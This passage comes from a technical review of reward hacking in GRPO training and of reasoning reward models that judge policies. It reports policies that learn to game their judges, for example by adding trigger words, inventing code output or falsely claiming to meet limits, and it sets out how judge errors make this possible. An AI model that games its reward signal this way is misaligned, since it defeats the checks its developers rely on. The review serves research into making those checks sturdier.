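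The formula describes where training would end if it had unlimited time and could adjust every probability freely. A real run can reinforce only the responses the policy produces. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained for 300 steps of 256 attempts each, or 76,800 in total. An exploit that started at one in 10,000 attempts would appear about eight times in such a run unless training made it more frequent. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, so the $\beta$ of a GRPO run can't be put directly into the formula. Some runs, including those of Lyu and colleagues, have no KL penalty. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, however rare they were at the start.

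### Why hard prompts reward exploits most

How strongly GRPO reinforces an exploit depends on how the other attempts in its group do. Suppose the reward model accepts or rejects each of eight attempts, for a reward of 1 or 0, and accepts a share $q$ of them. The average reward is then $q$. The standard deviation, which Lyu and colleagues calculate by dividing the squared differences by seven, is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. An accepted attempt therefore has the advantage

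$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

A rejected attempt has the advantage $-\sqrt{7q/(8(1-q))}$. (Dividing by eight instead of seven makes all these values about 7% larger.)

| Attempts accepted | $q$ | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 1/8 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 of 8 | 1/4 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 of 8 | 1/2 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 of 8 | 3/4 | 0.54 | −1.62 |

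On a hard prompt, most honest attempts fail, so an exploit that the reward model accepts may be the only success in its group and receive an advantage of about 2.5. On an easy prompt, an exploit accepted alongside five honest answers receives about 0.5, and a rejected exploit is penalized more than it would be on a hard prompt. An exploit that the reward model accepts half the time has an average advantage of about +1.1 when $q$ is 1/8, so training makes it more common. When $q$ is 3/4, its average advantage is about −0.5, so training suppresses it. In general, an exploit becomes more common only if the reward model accepts it more often than it accepts the group's attempts as a whole.

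In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the exploitable judges initially accepted 19% to 23% of attempts on hard prompts and 61% to 67% on easy ones. The policies came to exploit their judges only on hard prompts. The formula predicts this result, but the two sets of prompts also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

With graded scores, a slight but steady preference for the exploit is enough if the honest attempts score alike, as in the nuclear-test example.

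As the exploit spreads, $q$ rises and the advantage shrinks. Once the reward model accepts every attempt in a group, the exploit stops spreading, but the policy also stops learning anything useful from that prompt.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose tests show that a reward model accepts 20% of bad answers. It could have a 20% chance of accepting any bad answer, because its rationale sometimes contains a mistake, or it could always accept one kind of bad answer, which makes up a fifth of the bad answers tested, and never accept the others. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of error random and the second systematic. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is really good or bad, whereas a systematic error depends on what the prompt or the answer contains, so the policy may learn to trigger it.

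Repeated sampling removes only the first kind. If the reward model accepts a given answer with probability $a$ each time it judges it, a majority of five independent judgements accepts it with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} a^k (1-a)^{5-k}$$

If the reward model makes random errors 20% of the time, voting reduces the error rate to about 6%. If the errors are systematic, voting changes nothing. The reward model still accepts a fifth of the bad answers in the test set, and the policy can learn to write that kind of answer every time.

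Many exploits work only some of the time. If the reward model accepts an exploit in 60% of its judgements, a majority vote of five judgements accepts it about 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 about 85% of the time. Voting pushes every acceptance rate away from 50%, so it helps against exploits that usually fail but makes those that usually work more reliable. An exploit with a 40% acceptance rate would drop to about 32% with five votes, but the policy may still find a variant that the reward model accepts more than half the time. Averaging the scores instead would leave the 60% exploit's expected reward at 0.6 but remove most of the variation, so the exploit would earn about 0.6 on every attempt.

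Using several different reward models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a finding that nine leading judges together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

Unlike voting, longer reasoning can change how often the reward model accepts the exploit in a single judgment. If the reward model uses the extra text to redo a calculation, it might accept the exploit 10% of the time instead of 60%, and a majority of five would then accept it less than 1% of the time. But if the reasoning starts from a false claim in the attempt, more of it may only produce a better argument for the wrong verdict. Longer reasoning should therefore reduce careless slips, but whether it reduces a systematic error depends on whether it examines the source of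 that error. Neither theory nor an improvement in average accuracy is enough to tell whether it does.

### Is an imperfect reward model good enough?

Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about how much error training can withstand. The optimistic case has a theoretical basis in *Rate or Fate?* by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026). They summarise a reward model by the share of good answers it accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts, a quantity called $J$. A reward model that accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones has a $J$ of 0.5. If $w$ is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, they find that under GRPO it changes at the rate

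$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma}\, w^2 (1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right apart from $J$ and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out, and noise affects only how long this takes. Below zero, they take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python with artificially noisy rewards, accuracy rose or fell on either side of $J = 0$ as predicted.

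Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much noise a policy tolerates in practice. They trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and, with probability $f$, reversed all the test results for a whole group of attempts. A reversal turns every advantage into its negative, so the average advantage is

$$(1-f)A + f(-A) = (1-2f)A$$

Noise of 20% weakens the training signal by 40%, but the signal still pushes the policy in the right direction. With clean rewards, the policy scored 89.0% late in training. Its score was within one percentage point of that at every tested noise level up to 20%, and two points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

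Noise that flips individual attempts does more harm than noise that flips whole groups, because it scrambles the ranking within a group instead of occasionally reversing it. With 10% noise, the best score was 86.4% when individual attempts were flipped and 89.1% when whole groups were.

Egashira and colleagues argue that such results don't apply to systematic errors. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task with an exact check, and built specific errors into that check. Random errors and systematic rejections of good answers both slowed training but had little effect on the final result. When the check rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

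Wrongly accepting bad answers was worse. In one run reported by Gupta and Joshi, the check accepted any response that contained a particular polite opening word. The policy learned to add the word to otherwise sound reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a clean check. In another run, the check accepted any response that contained a word associated with programming. The policy began to write code and invent its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

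The outcome depended on the quality of the responses that contained a given phrase, which Egashira and colleagues measured as the average advantage those responses would have received from an error-free check. Phrases that were common at the start and appeared in worse-than-average answers led to collapse, while common phrases that appeared in good answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases that appeared in bad answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. This fits the point that a finite run may never reach the optimum in the KL formula.

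The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. One version of the check accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low. Accepting wrong answers on only one side reduced the number of errors at the start but led to worse policies, probably because it pushed them towards consistent over- or underestimates.

Distinguishing random errors from persistent ones resolves much of the dispute. Plesner and colleagues drew their noise afresh each time, so the policy could not learn to exploit it, and they say that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. They also ran two tests with language models as judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined to 65.2% while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Each test was a single run, and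 they did not identify an exploit, but the second result looks much more like reward hacking than harmless noise.

Rad and colleagues' theory can accommodate this because it allows $J$ to change during training. A reward model might at first accept 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, for a $J$ of 0.7. If the policy then finds a kind of bad answer that the reward model accepts 95% of the time, and nearly all its bad answers become that kind, $J$ falls to about −0.05 and training starts to favour wrong answers. The theory doesn't predict whether the policy will find such an answer. Lyu and colleagues measured two things that affect this: how often the starting policy produces a pattern and how often the judge accepts it. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO the largest gap in the field.

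Even random noise can do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. With a KL penalty, noise that would otherwise only slow training can permanently lower accuracy, because the weakened training signal and the penalty balance each other before the policy reaches full accuracy. The evidence that training tolerates noise also comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used one from the Qwen family.

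The optimistic results are therefore only partly reassuring for reward models that reason in writing. Some of a model's errors are random, and training can largely tolerate those. Others will be systematic, because the model's rationale depends on what the policy writes. A single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

### How far the data can take the policy

A separate line of research concerns how far one can safely optimise against a learned reward. It began with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton published in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and optimised against the proxies. The gold reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then levelled off or fell. They also varied the amount of preference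 data but found no clear law for its effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat training as choosing among responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the reward model learned from $M$ comparisons, a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, and the policy may move a KL distance of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most about

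$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

The best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, and always picking it produces a KL divergence of roughly $\log N$. This explains the dependence on $K$. The data imposes a second limit because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which only a fraction $p$ are relevant. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves information unused, and a larger one risks optimising the reward model's mistakes.

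More data helps very little under this law. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 41%. The safe KL budget also doubles, from about 7 to about 14.

To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained scalar reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they took 8,192 responses from a fixed policy and used the scalar models to select among them or reweight them. With the smallest model and noiseless preferences, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold reward reached, and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. With noisy preferences, $\log M$ did slightly better. The experiments strongly support the prediction that the highest gold reward grows slowly with $M$. They are less decisive about the square root, although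 its advantage was clearer with the larger models.

The theory does not cover exploits. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use a reward model that scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons. This model makes mistakes, but it does not overrate any kind of response on average. The law therefore describes how much a policy can gain but does not cover how badly training can go wrong.

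It is also unclear how the law applies to reward models that reason. The limit $\log(pM)$ assumes that all of the reward model's information about quality comes from its comparisons. A reasoning model can get more information while judging, for instance by checking a calculation or running code, so it might support a larger KL budget with the same data. It also has settings that the law doesn't include, such as the length of its rationales and the number of votes.

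The experiments also did not train a policy. All the responses came from the original model, so the experiments were unlikely to reveal exploits that it would not produce in 8,192 tries. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can learn to produce such exploits over hundreds of steps, including text that changes what the reward model writes in its rationale.

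## Tests of verdicts and written reasons, and training that corrects the reasons

Researchers usually test a reward model by showing it pairs of responses that people have already compared and counting how often it prefers the response people preferred. With a reasoning reward model, they can also check whether it prefers that response for good reasons. Several groups did this in 2026 and found that correct verdicts often came with poor reasons, and that training on verdicts alone could make the reasons worse.

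### Where reasoning improves verdicts

RewardBench contains response pairs from ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, using responses with subtle errors or misleading style. JudgeBench uses hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A judge that guessed would score about 50% on each benchmark.

Each pair in the table compares a scalar model with a reasoning model of roughly similar size. The scores for the smaller pair come from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and those for the larger pair come from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

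| Test | ArmoRM (scalar, 8B) | STEP-GRM (reasoning, 8B) | Skywork-Reward (scalar, 27B) | RM-R1 (reasoning, 32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.4% | 87.2% | – | – |
| RM-Bench, chat | 67.8% | 71.2% | 71.8% | 74.2% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 57.5% | 73.4% | 59.2% | 91.8% |
| RM-Bench, code | 53.1% | 64.2% | 56.6% | 74.1% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 92.4% | 93.9% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| JudgeBench | – | – | 65.0% | 78.8% |

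The reasoning models lead by 11 to 33 points on mathematics and code, where a judge can redo the work. On chat and safety they lead by one to three points, and on RewardBench the scalar model is ahead. The models also have different base models and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of the rationale.

Two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 show a similar pattern. The version built on a model already trained for long reasoning scored 83.9% on RM-Bench's math questions, compared with 67.0% for the one built on an ordinary chat model. But the long-reasoning version did worse on RM-Bench's safety questions (85.3% against 92.6%) and on RewardBench overall (80.1% against 85.2%).

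More reasoning makes less difference when a judge is already strong. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the small Qwen3-4B, all from 2025, with and without an extended thinking phase before the written judgement. Across three sets of comparisons, each model's thinking version was between 1.9 points less accurate and 2.5 points more accurate than its other version.

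Benchmark pairs may also be easier to judge than the attempts in a GRPO group, which all come from one policy and are often alike. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, imitated that situation by taking six answers to each question from a single model. They had each judge compare every pair in both orders, then measured its consistency without human labels. They counted how often swapping the order changed which answer the judge preferred, and how many preferences they would have to change to get a consistent ranking.

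The best of the thirteen judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of these hard cases. Deeper reasoning helped only slightly. Asking the judges to write a rubric first helped more, reducing order-dependent verdicts by 16.1% and contradictions in the ranking by 11.0%.

People were inconsistent too, on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. Some of the disagreement between judges and human labels is therefore noise in the labels, which may help explain why strong and weak judges score so similarly on some benchmarks.

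### Equal accuracy, different policies

Judges with similar accuracy can still differ in ways that matter in training. Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, a specialised reasoning reward model, with Qwen3-14B, a general language model prompted to judge. The two had almost the same accuracy on three test sets, but RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for its correct verdicts far more often.

| Test set | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness: RRM-32B | Spurious correctness: Qwen3-14B |
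|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that rest on unsound reasons:

$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts with unsound reasons}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}$$

In an example from the paper, a user has frozen during a presentation. One reply sympathises and offers advice for recovering, and the other coldly explains how anxiety works. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained against this judge could earn the same reward by adding bullet points to a cold reply.

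The researchers then trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each judge. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with a reference response that another model had written in advance. The policy received +1 for a win and −1 otherwise, and a response much longer than the reference counted as a loss. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on benchmarks of conversation, science, code and instruction following, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

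This comparison covers only two judges, which also differ in size and training, so it cannot show that unsound reasons caused the collapse. Lai and colleagues offer broader evidence from seven judges, including versions they trained themselves. They correlated the average benchmark score of each judge's policy with the judge's accuracy and with the share of all its verdicts that were both correct and soundly reasoned. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy and 0.92 to 0.96 for that share.

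That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. The published scores of the other six judges alone give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for sound correctness. Sound correctness still predicts better, but accuracy is no longer a poor predictor. The remaining difference is weak evidence because it comes from only six judges, two of which the researchers had trained to give sound reasons.

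Measuring spurious correctness also requires deciding which reasons are sound. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons. For RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, it was given the response people preferred and explained why, so its explanations may be plausible justifications rather than people's actual reasons. For HelpSteer3, it combined written comments from several human reviewers. Gemini-3-Pro also graded the judges' rationales against its own references, and when tested as a judge, it had the lowest spurious correctness of any judge, at 1.6% to 5.6%.

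Some of that advantage may come from Gemini-3-Pro recognising its own way of reasoning. But GPT-5 with thinking also scored low, at 3.4% to 11.7%, so the measure does not simply reward resemblance to Gemini. On 53 examples, the grading agreed closely with that of human graders (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). This check tested only whether rationales matched the references, so the references could still be wrong. The comparison of RRM-32B with Qwen3-14B is more reliable than the absolute percentages, because both models faced the same references and grader.

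Thinking before judging had a clearer effect on reasons than on verdicts. On HelpSteer3, it lowered spurious correctness from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5, from 15.7% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 44.8% to 34.9% for Qwen3-4B. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate instead rose from 24.9% to 29.5%, and it also rose on the other two test sets.

### Matching human reasons point by point

Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, started with human-written explanations from HelpSteer3. They had GPT-5 split each one into separate points, leaving out general remarks that cited no evidence. They kept examples with three to seven points.

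Each judge lists five reasons for its verdict. Another language model gives every combination of a human reason $i$ and a judge's reason $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for how well they match. A program then finds the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total, using each reason at most once. For $N$ examples, where example $k$ has $n_k$ human reasons, rationale consistency is

$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_k}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

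One-to-one pairing stops a judge from getting credit for several human points with one broad remark, such as that a response is more accurate.

In one example, the task is to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips and include the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. The human reviewer preferred response B, noting that response A leaves out the game's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3's reasons covered three of the reviewer's four points, including that A exceeds the limit.

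o3-mini covered none of them. It liked B's emoji and clear labels, and it credited B with a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking their length. B really had kept to the limit, so the verdict was right. But if a judge accepts such a heading as evidence, training can teach a policy to write the heading whether or not it is true. The policy in Liu and Wang's experiments that claimed to have followed its instructions, yet did worse on programmed checks, may have learned something similar.

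Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash also had similar accuracy but clearly different consistency. Even the best of the 19 models recovered only roughly two fifths of the points that people made, a score of about 0.4.

The other three fifths are not necessarily mistakes. A judge loses credit when it gives a valid reason that the reviewer did not mention, and a list of five reasons can't cover seven points made by a human. The score is therefore more useful for ranking judges than for estimating how often their reasons are wrong. The ranking seems stable. Replacing the Qwen model that did the matching with DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed the scores, and the order of the models was similar on creative writing that other people had annotated.

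Wang and colleagues call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means scheming, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. A judge that relies on emoji is using a poor criterion, but nothing in their experiments suggests that it is hiding a goal.

### Does the rationale produce the verdict?

A judge could give good reasons that played no part in its decision. It might favour a response for its length, then write the reasons a person would have given. The verdict nearly always agrees with the end of the rationale, but this doesn't show why the rationale reached that conclusion.

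Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether irrelevant information changes a judge's verdicts and explanations. In most of their experiments, the judge compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was better. The judge saw the pair without labels, with labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program, with those labels swapped, or with an uninformative badge. In a fifth condition, the judge gave a verdict with the swapped labels and then saw the labels switched back.

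When the five judges were asked for a direct verdict with a short explanation, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the labels were switched back. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made almost no difference (76% to 82%). The rate fell to between 5% and 22% when each judge first had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and then score the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer change.

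Explanations sometimes leaned towards the label even when swapping the labels did not change the verdict. Among the cases with unchanged verdicts, an automatic comparison classed about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations as leaning this way, compared with 10% or less for three of the other judges.

Asking for reasoning could also make a judge easier to mislead. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the share of verdicts favouring it rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with direct verdicts, by 9 to 14 points with the four criteria, and by at most two points with locked notes. A list of criteria may give a judge more ways to describe padding as a strength, such as completeness.

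These results come from older judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, tested only on summaries, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. With the original labels, direct verdicts moved only towards the summary that the label favoured, but with swapped labels they hardly moved that way. This is puzzling, because a judge that simply followed labels would have followed the swapped ones too.

Locked notes also led judges to declare a tie on 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs. A tie was the right answer for paraphrases, but in GRPO a group of ties produces no training signal. More fundamentally, Tapwal and colleagues changed the labels but not the rationales. They show that irrelevant information can affect both a verdict and its explanation, but not whether one causes the other. Their direct prompt also puts the verdict before the explanation, whereas a reasoning reward model writes its rationale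 first.

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open models as judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the more attractive response is deliberately the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the human label from the same judges' internal activations. It was right 84.6% of the time.

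Much of that success came from surface features. Always choosing the shorter response would have scored 79.9% on this test. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

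To find out what affects the verdict, the researchers edited the activations of 41 judges. An edit a little over halfway through the network was typically enough to reverse the verdict, although the verdict could be read off only at a much later layer. Switching off a few components reduced the preference for a response in a particular position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen components. The researchers could also remove the bias towards long responses, but this alone did not bring the verdicts closer to human labels.

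A judge can thus lean towards a response because of its length or position without its written reasons showing this. But the study edited activations rather than written reasons, and Mukherjee and Sitaram say they have not established that the judges used the information the probe found. The probe's advantage was large on benchmarks where length predicted the label, almost zero on JudgeBench, and absent when judges scored one response at a time against a rubric.

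*Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test, using judges of images and text. It keeps the evaluator and the responses the same and changes only the written rubric. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, reached 36.9% accuracy on VL-RewardBench with rubrics it wrote itself and 54.1% with rubrics from Proxy-GRM, the reward model the paper introduces.

Written criteria can therefore change a verdict considerably, but not necessarily by improving the evaluation. Proxy-GRM is given both responses before it writes the rubric, so it may choose criteria that favour the response it already rates higher. The rubric could then convey Proxy-GRM's verdict as well as a standard for judging the responses.

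When Wang and colleagues trained a judge by rewarding it only for matching human reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. A high score for the reasons therefore doesn't guarantee that the verdict, which becomes the agent's reward, follows from them.

### What training on verdicts does to reasons

The usual training rewards only correct verdicts, and in two studies it raised accuracy while measures of the rationale got worse. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, and its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5% while its spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, accuracy rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but local accuracy, the share of correct judgements on individual criteria, fell from 58.62% to 54.28%.

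Wang and colleagues saw rationale consistency fall from 0.25 to 0.21, and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. They also classified the flaws in individual reasons. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% before training to 62% afterwards. The trained judge often seemed to choose a winner first and then praise it.

With only two possible verdicts, a judge can earn much of the reward from surface features, and careful checking adds little. But the effect was not universal. Under the same training, the smaller Qwen3-8B's spurious correctness fell from 45.8% to 44.6% on HelpSteer3 and rose by one to two points on the other two test sets.

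### Rewarding the reasons as well

The remedy of Wang and colleagues multiplies a score for the rationale by the score for the verdict:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

A wrong verdict makes the product zero, however good the reasons are. The rationale's score depends on how many human reasons the judge recovers and how early it lists them. If $n$ is the number of human reasons, $P_k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match one, and $I_k$ is 1 if reason $k$ matches and 0 otherwise, then

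$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k P_k I_k$$

Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The score is $(1 + 2/3)/4$, or about 0.42. If the judge's fourth and fifth reasons were the matches instead, the score would be about 0.16. A judge therefore scores higher by putting its most important reasons first.

Compared with training on verdicts alone, training that also corrects the reasons raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter judge from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. Rationale consistency reached 0.37, compared with 0.25 before training. On creative writing it rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, so the reasons improved mostly on material like the training data.

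R-Align uses a stricter, all-or-nothing rule:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict is correct and a second model approves the reasons} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second model reads the reference reasons, identifies the decisive ones and checks whether the judge's rationale names them. The 14-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 29.2%, compared with 46.9% after training on verdicts alone. Its accuracy changed little, from 75.5% to 76.3%.

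Both rules need reference reasons for whole judgements. STEP-GRM, the method of Chen and colleagues, checks the judge's work one criterion at a time. The judge writes a rubric, decides for each criterion whether response A is better, response B is better or they tie, and then states an overall preference. A separate 4-billion-parameter checker sees the two responses and a single criterion, but none of the judge's decisions. If the judge writes $m$ criteria, decides $\ell_i$ on criterion $i$, and the checker decides $c_i$, the reward for agreement is

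$$R_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[\ell_i = c_i]$$

A judge that prefers A and rates A better on all four of its criteria gets only half of this reward if the checker agrees on two. The total reward is the sum of $R_{\text{crit}}$, a reward for a correct overall verdict, and a small bonus for the right format. A further training signal makes the judge more likely to write rubrics like those of a stronger model.

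| Training | Accuracy | Match with human criteria | Local accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a stronger model only | 72.75% | 30.18% | 58.62% |
| Then rewarding verdicts only | 74.93% | 27.43% | 54.28% |
| STEP-GRM without the criterion check | 75.56% | 32.47% | 56.45% |
| STEP-GRM without rubric guidance | 76.15% | 28.76% | 63.37% |
| Full STEP-GRM | 76.68% | 35.25% | 65.75% |

The results show that the method's rubric guidance mainly helps the judge choose relevant criteria, while its criterion check mainly helps the judge apply them. The method improved verdicts modestly on other benchmarks. For a 4-billion-parameter judge, accuracy was 85.3% instead of 83.5% on RewardBench and 74.0% instead of 73.2% on RM-Bench.

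A judge could still get a higher reward by choosing easy criteria, because the reward is for agreement on whatever criteria the judge writes. Only the rubric guidance discourages this. Also, nothing requires the overall preference to follow from the separate decisions.

Human explanations are expensive, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to stretch a small supply. Of their 60,000 training examples, 12,000 had human critiques and the rest only a preferred response. One model learned from the critiques to predict which points a good judgement should cover, and another marked each point as matched, missing or misstated. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ misstated points, the rationale's score is

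$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A misstated point counts twice as much against the score as a missing one. Three matched points with one missing and one misstated give 0.67, and with two missing they give 0.75. The judge receives a reward of 1 plus this score times a weight if its verdict is correct, and 0 otherwise. If all its attempts at an example fail, it is given the points it missed and tries again. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter judge trained this way reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 65.9% after training on verdicts alone.

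Li and colleagues also tested a reward for rationale consistency based on the Qwen team's work. It did no better than training on verdicts alone, as both scored 65.9%. The test was not quite fair, because that reward requires human critiques and only 12,000 examples had them. But the result suggests that the Qwen team's gains depend on having human critiques for much of the data.

Proxy-GRM does without reference reasons. Its reward model writes a rubric, and a second, frozen model receives the rubric and the responses and gives its own verdict. The reward model earns credit when both verdicts are correct:

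$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + R_{\text{proxy}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}}$$

The first two terms are +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Adding the second model raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 72.2% to 75.2%, but had little or no effect on two other benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues also tried seven rules that adjusted the verdict's reward based on whether the rubric had worked, and all did worse than simple addition. They suspect these rules make it harder for the model to learn whether its verdict or its rubric earned the reward. Multiplying the scores evidently worked for the Qwen team, so the best way to combine them may depend on how the rationale is scored.

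The second model was a better guide when it had learned only by copying good evaluations than when it had then also been trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts (75.2% against 73.4%). This fits the evidence that training on verdicts makes judges follow their criteria less faithfully.

### Who grades the reasons, and do better reasons make better policies?

A judge may learn to write reasons that score well with the model grading them, without reasoning any better. This is harder to rule out when the grading model, or a closely related one, also wrote the reference reasons and measured the improvement.

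| Method | Source of the reference reasons | Grader in training | Grader of the reasons in tests | Test on a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale × outcome | People; GPT-5 split them into points | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-R1 | Online |
| R-Align | Gemini-3-Pro, from labels or human comments | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini-3-Pro | Online |
| STEP-GRM | Qwen3.5-397B | A trained Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-Plus, against human feedback | Offline |
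| EnGRICH | People for a fifth of the examples; a trained model for the rest | A trained model | GPT-5.5, against human critiques | Online, 100 steps |
| Proxy-GRM | None | A trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Other models used its rubrics | None |

The Qwen team and EnGRICH most clearly separated the source of the reasons from the grader, since people wrote the original reasons and a model from another developer graded the results. R-Align used different graders for training and testing, but Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the references and decided whether the trained judges matched them. STEP-GRM used Qwen models throughout, although its final test relied on human feedback.

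Testing a judge by training a policy avoids part of this problem, because researchers can score the policy without looking at the judge's reasons. In the offline test of STEP-GRM, the reward model labelled a fixed set of response pairs, and a policy learned from the labels. That policy won 56.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, while a policy trained on labels from a scalar Skywork model won 55.1%. An offline policy can't search for the judge's weaknesses, because the judge never scores the responses that the policy learns to write.

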